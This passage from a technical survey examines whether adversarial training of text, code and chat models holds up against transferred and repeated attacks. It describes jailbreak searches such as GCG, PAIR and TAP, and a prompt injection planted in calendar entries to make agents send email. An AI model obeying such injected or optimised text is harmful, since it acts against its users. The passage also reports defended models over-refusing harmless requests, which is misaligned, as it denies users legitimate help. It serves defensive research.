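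This problem can get worse after adversarial training. Formento and colleagues give the example of a review that praises an actress and calls her part "a big, juicy role". The attack changed ordinary BERT's classification from positive to negative by replacing "juicy" with "fecund". To change the SemRoDe model's classification, it needed three swaps, which turned the phrase into "a momentous, juicy liability". A negative classification of that text is arguably right. Training removed a clear error in this case, but the success rate didn't show the improvement because the attack still counted as a success.

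Swaps that change the correct answer can also damage training, because the training loop keeps the old label on the changed text. Yoo and Qi tested a version of A2T that used masked-model swaps, the kind Tamber and colleagues used on scoring models, which can replace a word with its opposite. Training on these swaps tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary text, while training on synonyms often improved it. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

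### Code models trained on one attack and tested on others

In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (September 2026) could check more directly whether meaning was preserved, because some programs can be run before and after the attack. Their attack, Strike, uses a language model to insert harmless lines, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. It then uses a greedy search to rename variables and functions.

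Duan and colleagues compiled and ran about 88% of the eligible cases from a set of C functions with known security flaws. In more than 98% of these, the altered program behaved like the original in the test. Strike's success rate against the code model CodeBERT on the runnable cases fell only from 98.82% to 97.57% when they excluded successes that changed the program's behaviour. They could not run the programs for their other two tasks, so the evidence there is weaker.

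Duan and colleagues then studied robustness transfer. They split the test data in two, attacked the first half, and fine-tuned the code models on the altered programs and the original training data. They also attacked the second half and tested every fine-tuned model on the successful examples.

Strike's examples change both the names and the structure of a program. On vulnerability detection, three models trained on these examples classified an average of 68.62% of Strike's test examples correctly. The average was 55.36% after training on examples from CODA, which copies structures and names from other programs, and 50.84% after training on examples from ALERT, which only renames identifiers.

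Code summarisation, in which a model describes a program in words, allows a closer comparison between searches. ALERT and Du and colleagues' BeamAttack both only rename identifiers, but ALERT uses greedy and genetic search, while BeamAttack uses beam search. BLEU measures how many word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. The fine-tuned models had BLEU scores between 19 and 20 on unaltered programs.

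| Attack used for fine-tuning | Strike's examples | BeamAttack's examples | ALERT's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 10.48 | 12.96 | 13.56 |
| ALERT | 10.44 | 13.66 | 12.93 |

An attack counted as successful only if it reduced the BLEU score to 0, so every example in the table started from that score. For both ALERT's and BeamAttack's examples, training on the other attack helped slightly more than training on the same one. Taken at face value, these results mean that the protection carried over completely between the two attacks.

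### Fixed examples and repeated attacks

That conclusion would be too generous, because Duan and colleagues did not run the attacks again on the fine-tuned models. Let θ₀ be the model before fine-tuning and θ₁ the model afterwards. As before, A(x, θ) is the altered input that an attack finds against a model with parameters θ. The fixed test and the repeated attack measure different losses:

$$\text{fixed: } L(\theta_1, A(x,\theta_0), y)\qquad\qquad \text{repeated: } L(\theta_1, A(x,\theta_1), y)$$

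Suppose that renaming a variable from "count" to "buf" makes a model overlook a security flaw. Fine-tuning corrects this error, but now the name "tmp" has the same effect. The model passes a fixed test that reuses the old examples, but a new search would quickly find a name that fools it. Fixed tests therefore tend to overstate protection, because an attacker who keeps the old examples and also searches for new ones will always do at least as well as one who uses only the old examples.

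Testing only on examples that fooled the original model also exaggerates the improvement, because that model scores zero on them by definition. Almost any retraining will change some of the model's errors and raise that score, even if the new model makes just as many errors elsewhere. Duan and colleagues don't compare against a model fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary programs, which would show how much of the gain comes from retraining alone.

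Selection affects the scores in two further ways. The attacks start only from programs that the original model handled correctly, which are probably easier than average. This may be why the Strike-trained models scored 68.62% on attacked programs in vulnerability detection but only about 64% on unaltered ones. But the fixed set also leaves out programs on which the attack failed, which the model may handle most robustly. Duan and colleagues say that their scores describe these fixed sets, not robustness over the whole test distribution.

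A low score on a fixed set of adversarial examples is more reliable than a high one, because a high score doesn't show what a new search would find. The ALERT-trained models still failed on about half of Strike's old examples, which an attacker could reuse without a new search. Yoo and Qi report that A2T training raised BERT's accuracy on 1,000 old adversarial examples from 0% to over 70% on two datasets. Their repeated attacks are better evidence of protection, because the attacker could adapt to the trained model.

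A fixed test matches one real threat. If a company publishes a model and later deploys a hardened version, an attacker may still have the old copy and can use it as a surrogate. Such an attacker would send examples like those in the fixed set, which are made on the earlier version and transferred to the hardened one.

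## Do examples made on another model get through?

An earlier copy of a hardened model makes a good surrogate because the hardened version was trained from it. Most attackers have no such copy and must search on a model that someone else trained. Research on image classifiers found that examples made this way can defeat adversarial training that looks successful under direct attack. There is less evidence for text. Most studies of chat models test attacks on models that were trained to refuse harmful requests but not adversarially trained, so they provide only indirect evidence.

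### Image classifiers that resisted only direct attacks

The concern that examples made on another model might get through began with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, adversarially trained such classifiers with attacks that take a single gradient step, such as FGSM, and this protected them against single-step attacks. The paper also reports that single-step examples transfer somewhat better than multi-step ones. The trained classifiers therefore seemed safe from attackers without access to them, who would do best with a single step.

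Tramèr and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested this conclusion by computing perturbations on one model and applying them to others. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors under direct single-step attacks, but the trained models made more errors when the perturbations came from a different model. Since the direct attacks caused fewer errors despite having access to the trained model, they must have missed perturbations that would fool it.

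Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to a form of gradient masking. A single-step attack relies on the loss continuing to rise along the slope measured at the original image. Training had put small, sharp curves into the loss around each image, which made that slope a poor guide to the loss further away. The model had learned to make the attack produce weak perturbations instead of learning to withstand strong ones. Perturbations computed on the trained models were also weaker against undefended models, which strongly supports this explanation. If the trained models had become robust instead, their gradients could still have produced images that fooled a model with no defence.

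The notation from earlier sections shows why the training allowed this. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss on A(x, θ), the example that the attack finds against the current model. The parameters θ therefore affect the loss in two ways, through the model's answer and through the example it has to answer. Tramèr and colleagues removed the second route by making examples on other models, whose parameters θ_j stay fixed:

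$$\text{ordinary: } L(\theta, A(x,\theta), y)\qquad\qquad \text{ensemble: } L(\theta, A(x,\theta_j), y)$$

When the training examples are made on other models, changing the new classifier's parameters θ can't weaken them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a version of this method that runs FGSM on three pre-trained classifiers for every training image and trains the new classifier on the results. This also saves computation, since the examples don't have to be remade each time the new classifier changes.

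Tramèr and colleagues called the method ensemble adversarial training and reported strong robustness to transferred attacks on ImageNet. Their most robust model won the first round of a 2017 competition between defences. But the method loses the main advantage of the ordinary loop, which is that the attack adapts to the model. Like a fine-tuned code model that passes a test on old examples, a classifier could learn to handle everything its three surrogates produce and still fail under a new search run on the classifier itself. Tramèr and colleagues also tried training on a single-step attack that first moves in a random direction, but found that this gave little robustness to iterative attacks.

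Ensemble training works only to the extent that adversarial examples transfer between models. The survey argues that images that fool the three surrogates will probably fool the new classifier too, so they come close to the worst case that training should cover. If strings made on other language models seldom fool the target, the same method would fill the training set with harmless text.

### Suffixes made on other chat models

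Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes optimised on a few open models also worked on commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), tested this kind of transfer on 13 open chat models. They made suffixes on the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues, then sent them unchanged to all 13.

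They measured how much harm a suffix added. For a set of harmful requests,

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\bigr).$$

If a model complies with 3 of 25 requests on their own and 8 of 25 with the suffix, the suffix raises compliance by 20 percentage points. If we didn't subtract the compliance rate for the requests alone, every suffix would look effective on a model that often complies anyway.

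Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The average ΔASR was close to zero for all six. The suffixes worked better on some models that had only learned to imitate good responses, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, although OpenChat-3.5, from the same group, resisted them. Suffixes made on Vicuna with BEAST, which uses beam search instead of GCG, transferred just as inconsistently and did particularly badly against the preference-trained models.

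This is consistent with the earlier results. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original requests, step count and keyword-based test of success, they got similar success rates on the models that both studies used. They attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of target models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

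Direct attacks on several of the same targets did little better than transferred ones, so the near-zero transfer figures are not good evidence that surrogate attacks are weak. On Llama2-13B-Chat, suffixes optimised on the model itself achieved an average ΔASR of only 4 points, or one request in 25, although Meade and colleagues let GCG run for up to 24 hours. Transfer is unlikely to be high when even a search on the target's own parameters rarely succeeds. Meade and colleagues note that suffixes that transfer to these models may exist, but that GCG does not find them reliably.

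Meade and colleagues also tried to find out which kind of training makes a model robust to GCG. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on responses written by Llama2-7B-Chat. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as well as the original but was much less robust. GCG broke it within a few steps, while the original still had a ΔASR of zero after 100. Preference training was not enough either. A 1.3-billion-parameter model they trained on preferences was as easy to attack as its counterpart trained by imitation on the same data. They suggest this may be due to the model's size or to too little training data.

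None of the 13 models is hardened in the sense used here, and Meade and colleagues say that they did not study how defences affect transfer. The distinction is not sharp, though, because people had extensively attacked several of the preference-trained models during development to make them safer. Their resistance may come partly from training on attacks other than GCG's.

### Injections within and across model families

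One might expect similar models to share errors. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) test this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, using agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars. The attacker plants an instruction in a document or calendar entry that the agent will read, and succeeds if the agent carries it out. In one case, the user asks who is coming to a networking event, and the planted text tells the agent to email a greeting to a stranger. A program then checks whether the email was sent, so success is clear without a judge.

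Hofer and colleagues used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it. They then sent the resulting injections to seven other models. Some injections targeted a single task, while universal ones had to work across many.

| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
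| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections kept much of their effect even on a model almost 60 times larger than the surrogate. Universal injections were weaker on the surrogate than single-task injections but lost less of their effect when transferred to other models. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about 76% of their success rate on the surrogate, compared with 40% for single-task injections. This fits the idea that a search over one task picks up details that affect only the surrogate.

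The rates on the surrogate are high because Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only with injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once. Across all 80 pairs of user task and planted instruction in their main experiment, single-task GCG succeeded 23.0% of the time. Selecting injections this way makes sense for a study of transfer, but an attacker who sent every injection would succeed less often than the table shows.

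The injection also contains the attacker's instruction in plain words, and some agents obey such instructions without any optimised tokens. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a bare instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in a messaging environment and about 20% in a banking one, but almost never in the other two. Part of the success within the Qwen family may come from the instruction rather than from the tokens that GCG chose. Subtracting the bare instruction's success rate on each target, as Meade and colleagues did with bare requests, would isolate the effect of the tokens.

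The low rates on GPT-5 may reflect its general resistance to injections as well as the change of model family. Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, in which another language model writes injections and revises them after seeing how the target responds. TAP succeeded on 44.6% of attempts against Qwen3-4B but only 4.5% against GPT-5. A model that resists injections designed for it will probably also resist those made on another model. The transferred strings still understate the danger, since universal TAP injections succeeded at least once in four independent attempts on 30% of the task pairs on GPT-5.

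Hofer and colleagues used all of these models as their developers released them. The developers of the commercial models have not disclosed how much adversarial training they used. Meade and colleagues left such models out of most of their analysis, citing the possibility that developers had patched them against known suffixes or put filters in front of them.

### Does similarity between models predict transfer?

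Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, looked for the reason behind such family effects in the models' hidden representations. They gave the same harmful requests to 20 models and recorded each model's representations halfway through its layers. For each model they built a table K of how similar every request is to every other in that model's representation, adjusted so that its rows and columns average zero. They then compared two models' tables with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

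$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_1K_1)\,\text{tr}(K_2K_2)}}$$

Here tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. The result is 1 if both models arrange the requests in the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

Among pairs of models from the same family, CKA and the success of transferred GCG suffixes had a rank correlation of +0.91. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer because the models share internal structure. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they left out the model Hermes-2 on the grounds that suffixes transferred well from it but poorly to it. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78. Between models from different families, the correlation was −0.34, so attacks tended to transfer slightly less well between more similar models.

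The same-family correlation may also reflect differences between families. Of the 26 pairs behind it, 15 come from the Mistral family, whose members all have a CKA of about 1.00 with each other, and 10 come from the Llama family, where the values are lower. The Mistral family also includes some very easy targets, such as NeuralChat, against which between 60% and 82% of suffixes from every source succeeded. A strong correlation would appear if Mistral-type models were simply easier to attack, whichever surrogate was used.

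The results for Mistral-7B support the same conclusion. The counts that Wertheizer and colleagues report for each source add up to a 36% success rate for suffixes from the six other Mistral-family models and 34% for suffixes from 13 unrelated models. Suffixes made on Llama-3-8B worked on only 5 of 100 requests against that model, but on 31 against Mistral-7B. Suffixes made on Mistral-7B worked on 77 requests against Mistral-7B and 2 against Llama-3-8B. The choice of target mattered far more here than its relationship to the surrogate. Hofer and colleagues instead found a sharp boundary between model families, but their targets outside the Qwen family were all commercial models with strong defences of their own.

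### A defence designed against transferred suffixes

Wertheizer and colleagues also use the name AnchorRep for the defence they built on this idea. They train a small set of additional parameters to make the model's representations of harmful requests less similar, as measured by CKA, to those of another model, the anchor. Other terms in the loss push the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. The training uses 30 harmful requests and no adversarial examples, so it is not adversarial training.

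The transfer test ran 2,000 suffixes, 100 from each of 20 surrogate models, against five defended models. The defence cut the success rate from 36.6% to 1.1% on Mistral-7B and from 2.5% to 1.1% on Llama-3-8B. On the remaining three, suffixes from other models succeeded at most 0.4% of the time after the defence. Nearly all the evidence that the defence works against transfer comes from Mistral, because even before any defence, suffixes from other models succeeded on at most about 6% of requests against the other four.

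The ablation experiments, in which Wertheizer and colleagues removed or reweighted parts of the loss, raise doubts about the explanation. Without the CKA term, the transferred suffixes failed just as completely on Mistral, but refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in a standard test rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 under the chosen settings. The other terms were therefore enough to stop the suffixes, while the CKA term helped keep the model usable.

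Suffixes optimised for one request and attached to unrelated requests still worked on undefended Mistral 51.3% of the time, and poorly optimised suffixes did about as well as good ones. Wertheizer and colleagues infer that GCG finds a direction inside the model that all successful suffixes share. Mistral may instead comply with many harmful requests when almost any odd text follows them. Testing random suffixes of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations.

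Wertheizer and colleagues also ran attacks directly on the defended models. GCG's success rate fell by 36 percentage points on Mistral and 32 on Vicuna, but did not change on Llama-3. TAP's success rate on Llama-3 fell only from 50% to 42%. Testing the defended Llama-3 only with strings made on other models would have shown a success rate of 1.1%.

Wertheizer and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had designed or evaluated an earlier defence for transfer between models. This is too sweeping. The MixAT study, discussed below, includes a transfer test for language models, and ensemble adversarial training was designed from the start to protect image models against transferred attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues also tested four earlier defences, all of which alter hidden representations. Three of them cut the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral to below 2%, but they also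 garbled between 10% and 34% of the model's responses in the same test of harmless requests. A model can resist transferred attacks by becoming worse at answering anything, which the attack success rate alone doesn't measure.

### Transferred GCG and repeated BEAST on the same models

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) came close to testing robustness transfer. They attacked the same trained models with GCG strings made on a surrogate and with BEAST run on the target, but they had trained those models on preference pairs, not adversarial examples. They started with versions of three open models that other developers had modified to remove refusals, then taught them to refuse again. One group learned from the pairs in random order, and another from a schedule called Staged-Competence, which moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

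For the transfer test, Kumar and colleagues ran GCG on the ordinary release of each model, with its original refusals intact, and applied the resulting suffixes to the retrained versions, so the surrogate and target were closely related. They ran BEAST directly on every target, along with two other attacks: PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, and a random search over suffix tokens.

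The last column below gives the average for those three attacks, calculated from the five-attack averages Kumar and colleagues report. The column before the GCG figures gives the range of harmful response rates on three sets of requests with no attack.

| Target and training | No attack | Transferred GCG | Three re-run attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, random order | 15.6–28.9% | 23.6% | About 34% |
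| LLaMA-3-8B, staged | 7.8–20.6% | 10.4% | About 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, random order | 33.3–45.9% | 31.6% | About 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, staged | 9.7–18.4% | 13.4% | About 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, random order | 2.1–17.8% | 16.4% | About 34% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, staged | 0.3–6.6% | 2.7% | About 9% |

In every row, the success rate of transferred GCG lies within or below the range for requests without an attack. The suffixes may have added almost nothing, in which case the GCG column mostly measures how often the models comply with harmful requests anyway. This is only a suspicion, because the requests tested with and without GCG were different. Running the 398 requests from the GCG test without their suffixes would show whether it is correct.

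The re-run attacks succeeded more often than the transferred strings in every row. The staged schedule also helped less against them on two of the three models, so testing only transferred strings would overstate the improvement there. On Qwen3-8B, the schedule cut the success rate of transferred GCG by 58% but the average for the re-run attacks by only about 20%. On LLaMA-3-8B, the reductions were 56% and about 28%.

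The gap can't be attributed to the surrogate alone. GCG was run on 398 requests and the re-run attacks on only 40, and PAIR rephrases requests instead of adding tokens, which is a different threat model. Kumar and colleagues report that Staged-Competence also lowered BEAST's success rate on all three models. A cleaner comparison would have run both GCG and BEAST on the surrogate and on each target, using the same requests.

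### Does a hardened surrogate make stronger examples?

An attacker who expects the target to be adversarially trained may make examples on a model that is also adversarially trained. Experiments on image models gave conflicting results on whether this helps. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained on single-step attacks produced weaker examples than ordinary models did. Mądry and colleagues found the opposite for a target trained against projected gradient descent attacks. It lost far more accuracy to examples from a copy trained separately in the same way than to examples from an ordinary model.

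The type of training probably accounts for the difference. When a surrogate's gradients are masked, a search that relies on them finds poor examples. Multi-step training seems to leave the gradients usable. It also removes the easy errors from both the surrogate and the target, so any example the search still finds must exploit a weakness that survives training, and the hardened target is likely to share that weakness. If this reasoning is right, how a surrogate was made robust affects transfer more than whether it is robust.

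For text, the closest evidence comes from Meade and colleagues, who used their six preference-trained models as surrogates, singly and in pairs. None of the nine combinations produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter one, and vice versa. But this is weak evidence about hardened surrogates in general, because GCG often failed on the surrogate itself, leaving no successful attack to transfer. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models together, two drew no harmful response from either model.

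Applying the image results to text is risky for several reasons. Masked gradients would turn GCG into a random search, but on text that may weaken the attack very little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient shortlist with random proposals in two of their environments, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. If gradients help so little in a search on text, bad gradients can't hide many of the model's errors from it, and the main reason that surrogates beat direct attacks on images would not apply.

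Image classifiers trained on the same photographs learn the same task from the same labels. Chat models learn what to refuse from each developer's own data, so there is less reason to expect them to fail on the same strings. A surrogate may also split a string into different tokens than the target does, whereas image classifiers all take pixels as input. Text classifiers fall in between, because two spam filters trained on the same messages learn the same task from the same labels but may have different vocabularies.

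### Combinations that remain untested

The table sorts the text experiments by where the attacker searched and what training the target had received.

| Examples made on | Sent to | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models without adversarial training | Other chat models, as released | Meade and colleagues; Hofer and colleagues |
| The original release of the same model | Preference-trained versions | Kumar and colleagues |
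| 20 open chat models | Models defended without adversarial examples | Wertheizer and colleagues |
| An earlier version of the target | Models trained on word or variable-name swaps | Yoo and Qi; Duan and colleagues |
| A different model, not hardened | A classifier hardened against GCG | None of these studies |
| A model hardened against GCG or HotFlip | A model hardened against the same attack | None of these studies |

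The two empty rows matter most to an engineer who has trained a spam filter against GCG and wants to know whether outsiders can still get past it. There are also no results for BEAST strings made on a surrogate and sent to such a filter. MixAT's transfer test covers chat models trained on a mixture of attacks, so it doesn't show what training on one token-substitution attack achieves.

The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained would suit the missing experiment. They come from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and do the same tasks, so a tester could count successes without a judge. The tester could run GCG on three filters (an ordinary Pythia, a Pythia hardened with a different random seed from the target's, and a hardened Qwen2.5) and try the resulting strings on one hardened Pythia target. Each string would have to be at most ten tokens long under the target's tokenizer. Random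 strings of the same length would show how much of the effect came from the search, and a direct GCG attack on the target with the same messages would show which successes the transferred strings had missed.

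## Does training on several attacks, or a proof, give wider protection?

Training a model on one attack may not protect it from others. Training on several kinds of attack should make wider protection more likely, and a proof would guarantee protection against every change that the proof's rules permit. Researchers have trained chat models with up to 32 billion parameters on mixed attacks, but the proofs described below cover much smaller classifiers and a short list of permitted word swaps.

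### R2D2: a chat model trained on GCG suffixes

GCG needs about 20 minutes to make one suffix for a chat model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow for an ordinary training loop. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reduced the cost with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). It keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and improves them a little at a time:

1. Draw eight requests from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
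2. Update the model on these requests and on ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

If t is the harmful reply that GCG aims for, r is a fixed refusal and f(t | x′) is the probability that the model gives reply t to the attacked request x′, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\bigl(1-f(t\mid x')\bigr)-\log f(r\mid x')+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

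The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, the second makes the refusal more likely, and the third keeps the model useful. Over 500 updates, each place in the pool received about 110 GCG steps on average, compared with 500 in a standard attack.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2 and on 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. All the other attacks also succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr-7B, a chat model built from the same base model without R2D2. But robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need to include several different attacks.

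Some of R2D2's resistance came from refusing too much. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a request for dangerous instructions when it was worded as a command, then answered the same request when it was worded politely. Most training requests were commands, so the model had apparently learned to react to their grammar.

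Later tests support this explanation. *MIXAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 answered only 33.6% of the 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in a test called XSTest, compared with 98.8% for Zephyr-7B. Against R2D2, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of a sample of requests from HarmBench, the collection whose style R2D2 had learned, but on 87.5% of a sample of harmful requests from XSTest. Training on GCG had therefore taught R2D2 a shortcut that usually stopped PAIR too, as long as the requests resembled those in HarmBench.

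### Disturbing embeddings instead of tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with small changes to the embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, adds a disturbance δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request and keeps its length below a limit ε. For the Zephyr model, ε was 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Because embeddings vary smoothly, the attack can take gradient steps:

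$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta\log f(t\mid x+\delta^{(k)})\bigr)$$

The training loop takes ten steps to alter a request so that the model is more likely to give a harmful reply, then teaches the model to refuse the altered request. Xhonneux and colleagues count 20 passes through the model for each training example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and estimate that a whole training run takes at least 299 times less computation.

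This perturbation set doesn't contain GCG's suffixes. CAT moves the embeddings of tokens already in the request, usually to places where no token exists, whereas GCG adds new tokens. Even a perfect defence against CAT's perturbations therefore wouldn't guarantee any protection against GCG. In practice, much of the protection carried over. *MIXAT* reports that GCG's success rate on Zephyr-7B was 85% before CAT and 5% after it. Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma, with one of their losses but without perturbing the embeddings. It became no more robust, so the fine-tuning data alone can't explain the gains for that model.

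They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggested using the first as a low-compute proxy for the second. The significance level they report matches a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma, so the correlation is weak evidence about other models.

CAT protected Llama-3-8B against a token search that the model had not seen in training, but not against requests rewritten by another model. *MIXAT* found that CAT cut the success rate of GCG, the token search, from 47.5% to 7.5%. For the two attacks that rewrite requests, TAP's success rate stayed at 47.5% and PAIR's went from 67.5% to 70%.

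One run of the PAIR attack on 40 requests can't rank two defences such as R2D2 and CAT, because the attack involves a lot of chance. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while *MIXAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both used the first 40 suitable requests in HarmBench. When PAIR ran three times against the same CAT model, its success rate was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%.

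### Counting a request as broken if any attack breaks it

Averaging success rates over several attacks hides how much a determined attacker could do, since one success is enough. The per-input worst case counts a request as broken if at least one attack breaks it. If sⱼ(x) is 1 when attack j succeeds on request x and 0 otherwise, the rate over n requests is

$$W=\frac1n\sum_{x}\max_j s_j(x).$$

The per-input worst case, W, is at least as high as the highest single success rate and at most as high as the sum of the rates. Where it falls in that range depends on whether the attacks break the same requests. In the tests on R2D2, the success rates for seven attacks, including the plain request, average 21%, and the highest is 65%. W is 77.5%, or 31 of 40 requests.

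Adding an attack can raise W but never lower it, so two values of W are comparable only if they come from the same attacks run with the same settings. A rerun can change the result as much as a new attack can. Three runs of five attacks on the CAT model gave worst cases of 70%, 40% and 55%. If a request counted as broken when any of the three runs broke it, the combined figure would be at least 70%.

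W also leaves out attacks that nobody ran. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) reports that people succeeded more than 70% of the time with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, against defences whose published attack success rates were in single digits.

### MixAT: rephrased requests with disturbed embeddings

MixAT extends CAT with a second kind of attack, PAP, in which another language model rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Half of MixAT's training batches start from these rewritten requests, and the other half start from plain ones. In both cases, MixAT then disturbs the embeddings as CAT does and trains the model to refuse. The paper compares MixAT with R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs hidden representations.

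Writing R(x) for the rewritten versions of request x, the combined attack searches

$$\{\,x'+\delta\ :\ x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

A simpler variant, DualAT, uses either a rewritten version or perturbed embeddings for each request, never both. *MIXAT* compares these methods on Zephyr-7B. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, with a worst case that counts a request if any of the seven attacks succeeds on it. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

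| Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | PAP | Worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 15% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| PAP alone | 55% | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
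| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The model trained only on GCG and the model trained only on PAP had the same worst-case result, each against the attack it had not been trained on. R2D2, the GCG-trained model, stopped GCG but complied with most of the PAP requests, while the PAP-trained model stopped PAP but failed against GCG more than half the time. Testing with only one of the two attacks would have made one model look nearly secure and the other weak.

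MixAT also protected against attacks it wasn't trained on. PAIR and TAP each rewrite requests in their own way, and neither succeeded on any of the 40 requests. On Zephyr-7B, the beam search attack BEAST succeeded 87.5% of the time before training and 0% after either MixAT or CAT. On Llama-3-8B, BEAST's success rate fell from 12.5% to 0%, but GCG still succeeded on 22.5% of requests against the MixAT model. BEAST was therefore the weaker search here, so its failures are poor evidence that no successful suffix existed. *MIXAT* reports no BEAST result for R2D2, the only model in the comparison trained on GCG alone.

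Including GCG suffixes in a tenth of the training reduced the worst case further, but training took about eight times as long on the same type of GPU. *MIXAT* puts the cost of training Zephyr-7B at about $11 for MixAT, $80 for MixAT with GCG and $192 for R2D2. MixAT needs to attack the current model during training. When the training examples came only from the original model, the worst case rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B.

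The paper's summary puts MixAT's worst case below 20% and that of earlier defences above 50%. This is true for Zephyr-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but not for every model. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT's worst case was 25%, compared with 40% for a published LAT model. On Mistral-7B, at least one attack broke 52.5% of requests after MixAT, compared with 95% after CAT.

Testing on more requests also reveals more failures. Against Zephyr-7B trained with MixAT, the five attacks other than GCG and the human-written jailbreaks succeeded on none of 40 requests, but on 6.7% of requests in a test of 240.

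MixAT's main drawback is that it makes models refuse harmless requests. The share of harmless XSTest requests answered fell from 98% to 40% on Llama-3-8B, and from about 99% to between 40% and 47% on the two Qwen2.5 models. Llama-3-8B's conversation score, given by a language model acting as judge, also fell from 73 to 56 out of 100. Scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed, so someone who measured usefulness only with such exams would have missed most of the decline. How often a model refuses also depends on chance. Three Zephyr-7B models whose training differed only in the random seed answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the harmless requests.

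### Examples made on other models

*MIXAT* also tests whether prompts made for one model work on another. It uses TAP, PAIR and GCG to make prompts on each of three versions of Zephyr-7B (undefended, trained with CAT and trained with MixAT), then tries them on ten models based on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. The transferred prompts did worse than the same attack aimed directly at the target in 71 of the table's 81 comparisons, equally well in six and better in four.

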